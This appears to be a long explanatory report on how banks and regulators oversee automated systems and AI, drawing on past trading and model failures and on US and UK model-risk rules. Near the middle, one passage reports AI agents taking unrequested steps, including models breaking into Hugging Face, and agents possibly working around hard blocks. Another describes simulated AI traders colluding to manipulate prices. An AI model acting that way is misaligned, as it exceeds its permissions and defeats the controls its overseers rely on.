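In the Cambridge survey, none of the ten uses of AI with the widest gap between mature and less mature firms was in the front office. Mature firms were further ahead in areas such as human resources, cybersecurity, legal work and credit risk. If nervousness about customers were keeping firms' use of AI internal, one would expect confident, experienced firms to stand out mainly in customer-facing uses. The pattern may be partly because customer support was already common among beginners, leaving less room for a gap. But it suggests that firms keep finding internal uses for AI as they gain experience, rather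 than settling for them out of fear.

Customers' reluctance was not among the six obstacles that firms named most often in the Cambridge survey. Talent came first, followed by poor or missing data (40%), resources (29%), technology (28%), the difficulty of measuring returns (24%) and regulation (23%). Regulation matters more than its low position suggests, since 69% of firms also ranked clearer guidance as a top priority.

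The Bank of England (2026) heard similar answers at three roundtables with banks and insurers in late 2025. Participants blamed cautious risk departments, a shortage of skills, data protection assessments, slow contract negotiations with vendors and rules that differ between countries. Nearly all of these would delay an internal tool as well as a customer chatbot. The summary does not mention customer acceptance, but this is only weak evidence that firms weren't worried about it. As a supervisor, the Bank is mainly concerned with whether firms are sound, so participants may have kept their worries about customers for the FCA.

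Neither the surveys nor the official reviews compare firms or countries before and after a rule on customer-facing AI took effect, so they cannot separate the effect of caution from that of other changes at the time. In a comment printed in the Cambridge report, the IMF's Miguel Segoviano names the limited time dimension of the report's data as a key outstanding issue.

On this evidence, caution about customers helps explain why generative AI reached them late, but explains much less of why firms use so much of it internally. Caution is most plausible as a reason for shifting AI from customers to staff at small firms that can take on only one project at a time, and for tools that could serve either group. It is least plausible for coding tools and for models that were internal from the start.

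A better test would compare two similar countries, only one of which makes firms strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. Researchers would count the customer-facing and internal systems at comparable firms in both countries, before the rule took effect and two years later. If firms under the rule launched fewer chatbots but no more internal systems than the others, liability only reduced customer-facing use. If they launched fewer chatbots and more internal systems, liability shifted AI toward internal use. Researchers would have to count systems and not just compare percentages, since the share of AI that is internal would rise in both cases. The rule would also need serious penalties, because an award of C$812 is unlikely to change many investment plans.

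## What happened when earlier automation spread inside financial firms?

Financial firms automated trading and investment decades before they had chatbots, and regulators wrote specific rules only later. Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, had already retired one of its automated trading functions by 2003. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its rule on how brokers must control their direct access to exchanges in November 2010, and compliance began in July 2011. By then, Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, and one of its order routers alone accounted for 1% or more, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

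Money managers went further and automated whole investment decisions. AXA Rosenberg, a California firm owned by the French insurer AXA, managed 1,421 client portfolios with a model that chose investments largely without human involvement. The SEC had required investment advisers to have written compliance policies since 2003, but it left each firm to identify the risks in its own operations. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, did not bring its first case under its algorithmic trading rules until 2024, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers whose member advised the PRA.

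None of these systems was AI in the modern sense, but firms deployed them internally, and the people whose money the systems handled never saw them operate. Regulators have described several of the systems' failures in unusual detail.

### Two failures that lasted minutes

On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange opened a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code so that its router could take part. The router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and did not retest the function afterwards.

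In late July 2012 a Knight technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work. When the market opened on August 1, flagged orders reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that the exchanges had already filled. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight's staff tried to stop it by removing the new code from the seven updated servers, but this made those servers run Power Peg too.

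Knight lost more than $460 million. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight had a chance to avoid the loss because an internal system began emailing staff at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. It sent 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff watched positions pile up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the release could have prevented the event.

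The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes Citigroup's case almost minute by minute. On 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday, a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value in dollars. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created an order for $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

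The trader did check the total, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed, which was unavailable. The software used −1 as the price instead, so the field showed −58 million, which looked right.

A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override, and these cancelled $248 billion of the order. The trader overrode all the others without scrolling down. A second window showed the correct remaining total, $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. An algorithm began to sell the shares in small pieces over the day, and further automatic controls suspended most of its orders. By the time the trader cancelled the rest, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

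The trader noticed the problem at 9:07, eleven minutes after placing the order, when a risk screen showed a large and growing short position. The trader cancelled the order about three minutes later. The team that normally monitored such orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about oversized orders and did not pass them on. Its staff were calling other trading desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. Another monitoring team emailed that desk at 9:31 and followed up four hours later.

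A hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and its London desk got one eleven days after the incident.

Citigroup also had plenty of warning. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) lists criticism of the firm's controls by supervisors and internal auditors from 2018 onwards. In August 2020 auditors found that nobody monitored whether traders on other desks that used the same order software were right to override warnings. Three months later they tested 31 controls in the part of the business where the trader worked and judged 61% of them effective. The figure in 2018 had been 79%, although that audit covered fewer controls.

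### Three failures that stayed hidden

AXA Rosenberg's model had three parts. One estimated which shares were good value, another measured their risks, and a third, the optimizer, weighed the two and recommended a portfolio. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) explains that some risk figures reached the optimizer as decimals and others as percentages, and that the optimizer failed to convert the decimals. As an invented example, if one risk arrived as 4 (meaning 4%) and an equal risk as 0.04, the optimizer would treat the second as a hundred times smaller. Because of the error, the optimizer gave almost no weight to risks that many companies share, such as being in the same industry.

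Two programmers made the mistake, and the firm put their code into use in April 2007 without an independent check. Simulations before the launch did not reveal the mistake. (Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011), which draws on court papers, dates the error itself to January.) In June 2009 an employee comparing the model with its planned replacement got unexpected results and traced them to the missing conversion.

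The employee wanted to fix the error immediately, but Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, refused. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), he told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet and leave it unfixed until the new version was ready. Only he and a small group of trusted employees had full access to the code. Meanwhile, when clients complained that their portfolios were doing badly and were too exposed to particular industries, the firm blamed market volatility.

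The firm corrected the error in the American portfolios in September 2009 and in the others by early November. Some members of the committee that approved the change did not know that it corrected an error. The firm's policy required staff to report any control failure that cost more than $25,000. An employee told the chief executive about the error later in November. The firm told the SEC on March 31, 2010, the day examiners arrived at its offices, and told clients two weeks later. Consultants put the losses at $217 million across 608 portfolios, and the firm repaid that amount.

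At JPMorgan, the faulty system measured risk. Value at risk is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. A 95% value at risk of $100 million means the portfolio should lose more than that on only one day in twenty. Banks use the figure to limit how much traders can bet. In 2012 a trader nicknamed the London Whale built up a huge position in credit derivatives at JPMorgan's chief investment office. Credit derivatives are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion.

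The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* notes that the bank changed its value-at-risk model while it was incurring the losses. The new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand. The consultancy Calleam, summarising the bank's own investigation, reports that the internal reviewers called this process "error prone" but approved the model anyway. They attached a plan to automate the process, but nobody checked whether this was done. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that an error in one formula lowered the calculated value at risk.

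An error like this can let a desk exceed its risk limit while appearing to stay within it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a desk's value at risk is capped at 100 and each block of contracts adds 1. The desk can hold 100 blocks, but if a formula halves the estimate, it can hold 200 before the reported figure reaches the cap.

A person chose the position that lost $6.2 billion, though, and JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) laid only part of the blame on the spreadsheet error. It also concluded that the office's "judgment, execution and escalation" had been poor. Senior managers stopped the trading in March 2012, before the press had reported on it, and the bank's chairman, Jamie Dimon, announced the losses on May 10.

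The most recent case involves Two Sigma, an American hedge fund company. *SEC settles charges against US hedge fund over investment model vulnerabilities* reports the regulator's finding that the company knew its investment models were vulnerable but had no written policies to address this. It also failed to supervise an employee who altered more than a dozen models without permission.

The SEC later charged that employee, Jian Wu. Its *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 Wu changed at least fourteen models to copy the forecasts of Two Sigma's other models, while presenting them as original. Wu allegedly earned millions of dollars in extra pay as a result. Copying is harmful because a company that combines many models will count the copied forecast twice and bet more heavily on it. Two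 Sigma's trades departed from its intended strategies, and some clients lost at least $165 million, which the company repaid. No court has tested these allegations. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC-Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) reports that Wu also faced criminal charges and was a fugitive in September 2025.

| Case and fault | Loss | Control missing or ignored | Who noticed | First internal sign to correction | First internal sign to disclosure |
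|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight: old code on one of eight servers | Over $460m, the firm's own | Second check of the release; automatic stop | Staff, after the market opened; they had ignored 97 emails | About 2¼ hours | About 1½ hours, when the faulty orders reached the market |
| Citigroup: value typed in the quantity field | $48m, the firm's own | Hard block on an order's total value | The trader | 14 minutes to cancel; 11 days to add the block | Within minutes, through falling prices |
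| AXA Rosenberg: decimals not converted to percentages | $217m, clients' | Independent check of the code | An employee testing the next version | 3 months in the US, over 4 elsewhere | 9 months to the SEC, over 9 to clients |
| JPMorgan: formula error in a spreadsheet | At least $6.2bn, the firm's own, only partly due to the error | Follow-up on the reviewers' warning | Reviewers saw the risk of errors | Nobody followed up the warning | Losses announced in May 2012; report on the error in January 2013 |
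| Two Sigma: unauthorised changes to models | At least $165m, clients', since repaid | Written policies on known weaknesses; supervision | Two Sigma, which reported the problem itself | Up to 21 months from the first alleged change | Two Sigma reported it in 2023 |

### Why some faults surfaced faster

Knight and Citigroup sent huge orders into public markets, where they moved prices. Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading volume in 37 stocks during that period, and the prices of those stocks moved by more than 10%. Both firms could also tell that something was wrong without knowing the cause, because they knew what the result should have been. Knight's customers had placed 212 orders, and Knight would have caught the mismatch at once if it had had a program that compared the orders entering its router with those leaving it.

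AXA Rosenberg's clients complained for months but could not identify the cause, because nobody knew what their portfolios should have earned. The error made returns somewhat worse, and portfolios do badly for many other reasons. As an invented example, suppose an error lowers a client's return by 1 percentage point a year, while ordinary luck moves it by about 5 points up or down. If each year's luck is independent, its effect on the average return over T years is about 5/√T points. A common rule of thumb for telling a real effect from chance is that it should be twice that size, which for a 1-point loss takes 100 years of returns. The employee who ran two versions of the model side by side could identify the cause because the comparison removed the luck.

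People also had reasons to keep the slower failures quiet. Rosenberg had built the original model and owned or controlled 21% of the company, and Wu's pay alledgedly depended on his models looking original. In both cases, clients lost the money at first. Knight and Citigroup were losing their own money, so they had reason to stop quickly. But this can't fully explain the difference in speed, because JPMorgan also lost its own money and still took months.

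The damage at Knight and Citigroup showed up in the markets quickly, but the weaknesses behind it had not. The defect in Power Peg had been on Knight's servers for seven years, and Citigroup's London desk went without the hard block for nine years after New York got one. An earlier weakness at Citigroup also went undetected for months. In January 2021, its engineers switched off a duplicate check, and a software bug switched off several other controls with it. Nobody at the firm noticed until May, when an exchange spotted about 600 orders a second for a single company's shares. Citigroup's monitors had received no warning because the bug had disabled the control that would have sent it. The system had generated more than a million orders by the time staff stopped them.

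A fault can produce an obviously wrong result or make many results slightly worse. Wells Fargo's miscalculation of attorneys' fees was the second kind.

### How much five cases can prove

These cases are a selected sample, because regulators publish an order only after somebody has found a fault and the regulator has decided to punish it. Trading errors that move the whole market are hard to hide, so the largest probably all become known. But an error in a portfolio model can go unnoticed or unreported, and the longest-lasting ones may still be running, so the published record probably understates how common such errors are. It also leaves out faults that firms found and fixed in a day, so the nine months of silence at AXA Rosenberg is little evidence of how long a typical error lasts.

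Most automation ran without scandal. Knight's router routinely handled at least one in every hundred US share trades, and the other errors that the SEC describes from the preceding year were much smaller, such as a loss of nearly $7.5 million when staff left test data in a live system. The SEC also credits automated trading with faster execution and some lower costs. Calculating a failure rate, or comparing automation fairly with people doing the same work by hand, would require a count of all the systems in use, including those that worked. The five orders don't provide that count, so they don't show that automation made finance more dangerous overall.

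People also caused much of the harm. A trader mistyped the Citigroup order, Rosenberg chose to hide a known error, and Wu allegedly committed fraud. Automation increased the scale of the harm. One missing conversion affected 608 portfolios, and one missed server led to 4 million trades. At Citigroup, automation also did the most to contain the mistake. About 0.3% of the $444 billion order reached the market, partly because of hard blocks and suspensions and partly because the algorithm was designed to sell slowly.

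All five firms were already under supervision, which suggests that putting internal AI under a regulator would not be enough. Knight had been subject to the market access rule for a year. Its compliance department had reviewed its controls and decided that they satisfied the rule, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The PRA had repeatedly criticized Citigroup for four years. By the end of May 2022, Citigroup had fixed a large majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had identified, but the block it needed was missing on the day of the failure.

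Supervision did seem to help at AXA Rosenberg. The firm held a series of board meetings after learning that examiners were coming, and confessed at the end of the examiners' first day. It had just finished an internal investigation and taken legal advice, so it might have confessed anyway, but the examination probably determined when it did.

Knight, AXA Rosenberg and Barr Rosenberg settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings in its orders. The basic sequence of events in the orders is probably reliable, since the firms supplied much of the evidence. Claims about what would have prevented a failure are less certain because regulators made them with hindsight.

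These cases bear on only one part of the displacement claim, whether internal systems get weaker oversight. Nothing in the orders suggests that a firm automated its trading or portfolios because it was nervous about dealing with customers. The cases do show that a fault in an internal system can harm a supervised firm's clients for years if the effects are spread thinly enough.

### What carries over to AI

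Language models pose almost the same problem of small, scattered errors. A model that summarises loan applications might describe one group of borrowers slightly less favourably than it should. Each summary would look reasonable, and the bank would have no correct summary to compare it with. As with AXA Rosenberg's portfolios, the fault would show up only if somebody thought to compare many cases.

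Many firms rely on human approval to keep AI agents safe, as UBS does for trades and transfers, but the Citigroup trade shows that this check can fail. The trader had to approve the order twice, with 711 warnings on one screen and the correct total on the next, and approved it both times. Approval works better when the person sees few requests and can easily tell a bad one from a good one. An adviser who approves agents' requests all day may miss errors as the trader did.

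An employee who can rewrite an AI system's instructions can change thousands of its later decisions. At Two Sigma, Wu allegedly altered investment models in much the same way for 21 months. The AXA Rosenberg case shows that a fault is also easier to hide when only a few people can inspect the system.

A disaster like Knight's seems less likely with the AI agents that financial firms now use. It required a system that could place orders very quickly without anyone approving them, and few British firms expect to let agents execute trades soon. If that changes, the comparison with Knight will be much closer.

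Other lessons apply poorly to large language models because the older systems were easier to diagnose. AXA Rosenberg's employee could trace strange results to one missing conversion, and consultants could then estimate what it had cost each portfolio. A large language model has no single line of code that explains a bad loan summary, and it may give different answers to the same question. Comparing two versions will turn up many differences, most of them harmless. This makes it harder to find a fault and to work out who was harmed and by how much.

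AI could make some faults easier to catch. Knight's 97 emails went unread because people don't read automated messages. A language model could read them all and call somebody, but it would still need the authority to interrupt a busy trading desk, or a person who took its warnings seriously.

The older systems also had no way to work around their controls. Power Peg did a great deal of damage, but it only followed its instructions, and at AXA Rosenberg people hid the error, not the software. AI agents can take steps that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. A firm can expect ordinary trading software to stop at a hard block, but it has to check whether an AI agent can find a way around one.

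## What must banks do to check internal models, and what do the rules leave out?

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, the guidance that banks in the United States used to check their internal models for the next fifteen years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance's central idea was that the people who build a model are badly placed to judge it, so someone else should check it before the bank relies on it and throughout its use. On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2, which keeps this idea but does not apply it to generative AI or AI agents.

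### One credit model, step by step

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict whether a small business will default within a year of taking out a loan. Loan officers see the score, and applicants never do. (The bank and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the guidance.)

The bank starts by entering the model in its inventory, a list of all its models in use or under development. The entry records the model's purpose, data sources and known limits, and who is responsible for it. Without the inventory, validators could miss models they should test, and the bank couldn't see when several models share the same faulty data.

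Next the bank rates the model's materiality. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases this rating on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much business relies on its output. A model used to make decisions about $2 billion of lending gets a high rating and a thorough review. One that forecasts how many people will visit a branch may get little more than an inventory entry and an occasional check that it hasn't been put to an important use.

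Exposure and purpose both mainly measure a model's importance to the bank. The agencies now define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas SR 11-7 covered any adverse consequences, including damage to the bank's reputation. Harm to customers that costs the bank little may therefore get little weight, as with the British survey's ratings.

The next step is independent validation by people who did not build the model and do not profit from its use. They first review the design and find that the builders trained the model only on businesses the bank had approved, so it has learned nothing about the applicants the bank used to turn away. They then test the model on 5,000 older loans that the builders had kept out of the training data. The model gave each loan a 2% chance of default, so about 100 should have defaulted, but 130 did. If defaults were independent,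 the number would typically vary by about √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or roughly 10, so an excess of 30 is three times the typical variation. The validators have to work out whether the model underestimates the risk of default or a bad year hurt many borrowers at once.

Finding a fault in a model is useful only if someone has to act on it. The agencies use the term "effective challenge" for criticism by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. SR 11-7 also recommended that control staff have the authority to restrict a model's use. If validators report to a head of lending who has promised the model by the end of the quarter, they may be overruled even when they are right. JPMorgan's reviewers approved the bank's value-at-risk model even though they recognised that its spreadsheets were prone to error.

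Banks normally finish validating a model before they use it. The agencies accept that an urgent business need may force a bank to start earlier. The bank should then tell users about the model's limits and add controls. Our bank, for example, might let loan officers use the score only for loans under $50,000 until the validators are done.

After the launch, the bank keeps monitoring the model. Defaults take up to a year to appear, so the bank also needs a quicker warning. One common method is to check whether today's applicants still resemble those in the training data, which credit analysts measure with the population stability index. For each group of applicants, they take its current share, a, and its share when the bank built the model, e, and add up (a − e) × ln(a/e) across the groups. If restaurants rise from 20% to 35% of applicants and all other businesses fall from 80% to 65%, the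 index is about 0.115. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 calls for a closer look and one above 0.25 means the population has changed substantially. In this example, the index shows that the mix of applicants has shifted since the bank built the model, but not whether the model is wrong about restaurants.

### What the agencies changed in 2026

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. The 2026 definition requires the method to be "complex" and drops the word "mathematical". The agencies also exclude simple arithmetic, such as a calculation in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules not based on statistical, economic or financial theory.

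This spares banks from validating trivial spreadsheets, but simple software can do serious harm. Wells Fargo's underwriting tool miscalculated attorneys' fees because of an arithmetic error, and Knight Capital's router followed fixed instructions. Under the new definition, the underwriting tool might not count as a model, and the router almost certainly would not, even if Knight had been a bank. Banks validate complicated formulas because experts may disagree about their assumptions, but an error in a simple formula can also last eight years if nobody checks it.

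The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks generally fall outside it unless they rely on many complex models or do business that community banks usually don't. The new text also lacks SR 11-7's expectation that banks review each model at least once a year. The timing of reviews now depends on the model and on practical constraints. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models annually.

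The 2026 guidance is also explicitly voluntary. The agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". This mostly repeats an existing limit, since SR 11-7 was not law either and the agencies adopted regulations in 2021 that stop examiners from criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or to behave in an "unsafe or unsound" way. But that case is harder to make, and probably much harder before a model has lost money than after.

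The OCC withdrew some of its examiners' material on the same day, including the model risk booklet in their handbook and a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models.

### Why generative AI is outside the guidance

The agencies said in a footnote that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, so our bank has to consider it for its default model, even if that model uses machine learning. But if the bank rents a language model to summarise applications for the loan officer, the guidance does not cover the summaries.

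The agencies' reason has some merit. The validators could compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but there is no record of the correct summary of a loan application to check a language model's version against. A language model may also give different answers to the same question, and its vendor may replace it within months. Detailed instructions written in April 2026 could soon have become useless or led banks to run tests that suit older models and reveal little about new ones.

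That is a good argument against prescribing tests, but a weak one against the rest of model risk management. Even as the technology changes, a bank can list its generative AI systems, rate the harm they could do, name someone responsible for them and give a reviewer the power to stop them. The guidance is broad enough to allow this, since it lets each bank choose methods that suit its models. The agencies could have kept generative AI in scope for these practices and postponed deciding how to validate it.

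The exclusion's effect also depends on how the bank uses the language model's output, so the same error could get a validator's attention in one design but not in another. If the language model extracts a business's income from its accounts and passes the number to the default model, the bank should check that number, because data quality is part of validating the default model. If the loan officer instead reads the summary and forms an opinion, no covered model is involved.

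Banks still have duties for systems that the guidance leaves out. The agencies wrote in the same footnote that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for these systems. The prohibition on unsafe and unsound practices still applies, and so do lending laws. Using generative AI doesn't excuse a bank that discriminates against a borrower. But examiners lack an agreed description of good practice for judging a bank's controls.

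In April the OCC said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request would only collect comments, so the agencies would still have to write any guidance afterwards.

### Trading rules control the order, not the model

Regulators took a different approach to automated trading. Under the SEC's market access rule, a broker must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders whose price or size looks wrong. The broker must manage these controls itself, review them regularly, and have its chief executive certify them every year.

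European Union rules, in force since January 2018, apply earlier in a system's life. A firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it and before any substantial change. It must monitor its orders in real time, with alerts within five seconds, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. It must assess its systems every year. Britain copied these requirements into its law when it left the EU.

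The controls at the exchange gateway have a major advantage over model risk management because they apply to the order itself, so nobody has to decide whether a model, ordinary software or an AI agent produced it. A $10 million limit stops an $11 million order from any of them, provided the agent cannot change the limit. The controls therefore also cover systems that the American model guidance excludes.

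But an order can pass every check and still be part of a problem. The formula error at AXA Rosenberg produced ordinary-looking portfolios, and no size limit would have caught it. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School study that simulated AI programs trading with one another. The programs could gradually come to manipulate prices by repeatedly reacting to each other's moves, without communicating. Each firm's controls would cover only that firm's orders. There is also no obvious equivalent of these limits for a loan summary or a reply to a complaint, because nobody can set a number in advance that separates good from bad.

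### Making a named person answerable

Britain also holds individual managers accountable. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, firms must designate senior managers for the activities in which they use AI. Each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This applies to both internal and bought systems. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over his supervision of an outsourced IT migration that went badly wrong in 2018.

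The FCA applied the same principle to agents in November 2026. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what the FCA expects from firms and from the technology companies and social media platforms that want to offer agentic products in finance. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that legal obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, so a manager can't blame the agent.

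The Bank of England's *FS2/23* summarises replies to an October 2022 discussion paper. Respondents considered their governance structures and the senior managers regime sufficient for the risks of AI. They had reason to say so if the alternative was new rules, and they were writing before agents were common. Mills's 2026 review for the FCA also left the regime alone, although the law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI.

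It is unclear what counts as reasonable steps. A manager responsible for a credit team can read a sample of its decisions. But if an agent makes thousands of decisions a day, the manager depends on the firm's monitoring and must judge in advance whether it is good enough. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complains in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the FCA's recent examples of good practice do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

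### Britain's wider definition of a model

The PRA's principles for model risk management, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. As under SR 11-7, banks should identify and rate their models, govern them, develop them carefully, validate them independently and limit the damage when models perform badly. A bank must also make one senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The principles apply only to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, so they don't cover many smaller banks.

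The PRA's definition of a model is broader than the American one. It covers qualitative output, which plausibly includes a written summary, and the PRA asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based tools that affect important decisions. British validators face the same problem of testing text that has no correct answer, but the PRA has not told them that it is out of scope.

| System inside a large bank | US model guidance, 2026 | PRA principles |
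|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts loan defaults | Yes | Yes |
| Simple arithmetic tool that decides who gets easier loan terms | No | Probably not as a model; similar controls if it is complex and important |
| Language model that summarises loan applications | No | Probably yes |
| Coding agent | No | Unclear |
| Generative chatbot for customers | No | Probably yes |

British banks have to read more than the PRA's principles. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts five bodies that produced material on AI in financial services within 18 months, each with its own mandate and legal tools. The FCA has no equivalent rulebook for models and has long said it will not introduce AI-specific regulation. Even so, good practice for asset managers increasingly includes model validation and performance monitoring, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide to the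 British rules, quotes the regulator's promise to "intervene in cases of egregious failures that are not dealt with". That gives firms room to experiment but little help to a validator who has found a small, persistent error.

In 2026 the Financial Stability Board, an international body, proposed practices for AI and planned to publish a final version that October. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Board distinguishes six forms of human oversight, ranging from a person approving every decision, through people stepping in only for exceptions, to high-level command of the whole system. The proposals also cover "kill switches" for stopping a system immediately and ways for people to contest its outputs.

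The Board describes extra steps that some institutions already take for agents. They give each agent its own identifier, require human approval before it deals with outside systems, and control its ability to carry out transactions, especially with customers' money. The identifier matters because if an agent works under an employee's login, the bank's records will show that the employee moved the money, and an investigator may never learn that software did it.

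The Board, which includes the Federal Reserve, can't compel anyone to adopt these practices. But the practices show that supervisors could describe sensible controls for agents in 2026, even though the technology was changing quickly.

Supervisors are also losing confidence in having a human approve each decision. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), executives from the Bank of England and the Board suggest that keeping someone accountable overall matters more. The case of the Citigroup trader who clicked through 711 warnings supports their view. However, accountability gives a manager a reason to prevent errors but no means of noticing them, so the firm also has to monitor the system while it runs.

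### Fewer checks after launch

Of the British firms that completed the full 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 94% had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, according to DIGIT. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and similar shares reported periodic reviews and leakage testing, which checks whether a system reveals confidential information.

Some of the missing half may run only low-risk tools, for which a policy and a quick check before launch could be enough. The published percentages also count firms, not systems, so a firm may monitor its credit models closely and its office assistants not at all. But most of these firms had already deployed agents, and a test before launch can't show how an agent will behave once staff use it for new tasks or its vendor changes the model.

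The Mills review similarly recommends that model risk management extend "beyond validation at the point of deployment toward live monitoring", as quoted by Global Relay, a compliance technology company. Global Relay sells monitoring products, so it has an interest in this advice, but AXA Rosenberg's error, which simulations before launch had missed, supports it. The review also proposes sorting uses of AI by how autonomous they are, to decide how much human oversight each needs.

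The survey also shows how much depends on firms' own ratings. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that firms rated about 7% of their systems highly material, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems rose. For both to be true, the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled, since 16 divided by 7 is about 2.3. Much of the change probably comes from the addition of many minor tools, but firms may also have become more lenient in their ratings, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. This matters because a low rating usually means a light review.

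Almost half of respondents reported ten or fewer systems, while the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of the total. The share of systems rated highly material therefore depends heavily on how those ten firms rate their own systems.

### Systems the bank did not build

Validation is hardest when the model comes from an outside supplier, as more than half of British firms' highly material systems now do. Wraight reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI they developed themselves, while 24% had deep knowledge of third-party AI, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. The most commonly chosen difficulty in governing AI was applying model risk management to suppliers' models, which 54% selected.

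For the models their guidance still covers, the American agencies recognise that a supplier may keep its code, data and methods secret, but they still expect the bank to learn how the model works, have somebody validate it and compare its results with actual outcomes. A bank can do this for a credit score because it can see which borrowers repay, even if it never sees the formula. This is much harder with a rented language model, which the US guidance no longer covers.

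A supplier can also update its model after the bank has tested it, leaving the bank with a report on a model it no longer uses. A contract can require notice of changes or let the bank stay on an old version for a time, and the bank can rerun a fixed set of test cases whenever the version changes. These measures only help if the bank knows about the update, which is another reason to keep monitoring the model.

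MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports that the FCA held discussions with about 140 firms during 2025 and found that assessing suppliers' AI against a firm's own risk framework was a "challenge". The regulator published this finding in April 2026 without adding any new expectations.

One supplier's failure can affect many banks at once, even if each bank has validated its own systems properly. The three largest providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that British firms reported. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Mills's review treats shared dependence on AI as a risk outside the supervision of individual firms.

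Britain has so far responded with a regime for critical third parties. The Treasury has designated four companies, the relevant Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle businesses, and regulators were due to begin overseeing them on 13 July 2026. Wraight explains that this oversight concerns resilience and doesn't relieve banks of their own checks. It is meant to keep the service running, so a cloud company could meet the standard while hosting a model that describes some borrowers unfairly.

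### What the FCA found in practice

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision, its discussions with firms and its own testing programmes. Firms had asked for something like it. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), says firms welcomed the FCA's refusal to write special rules for AI but struggled to apply the existing rules to new situations. A parliamentary committee had also recommended practical guidance by the end of the year.

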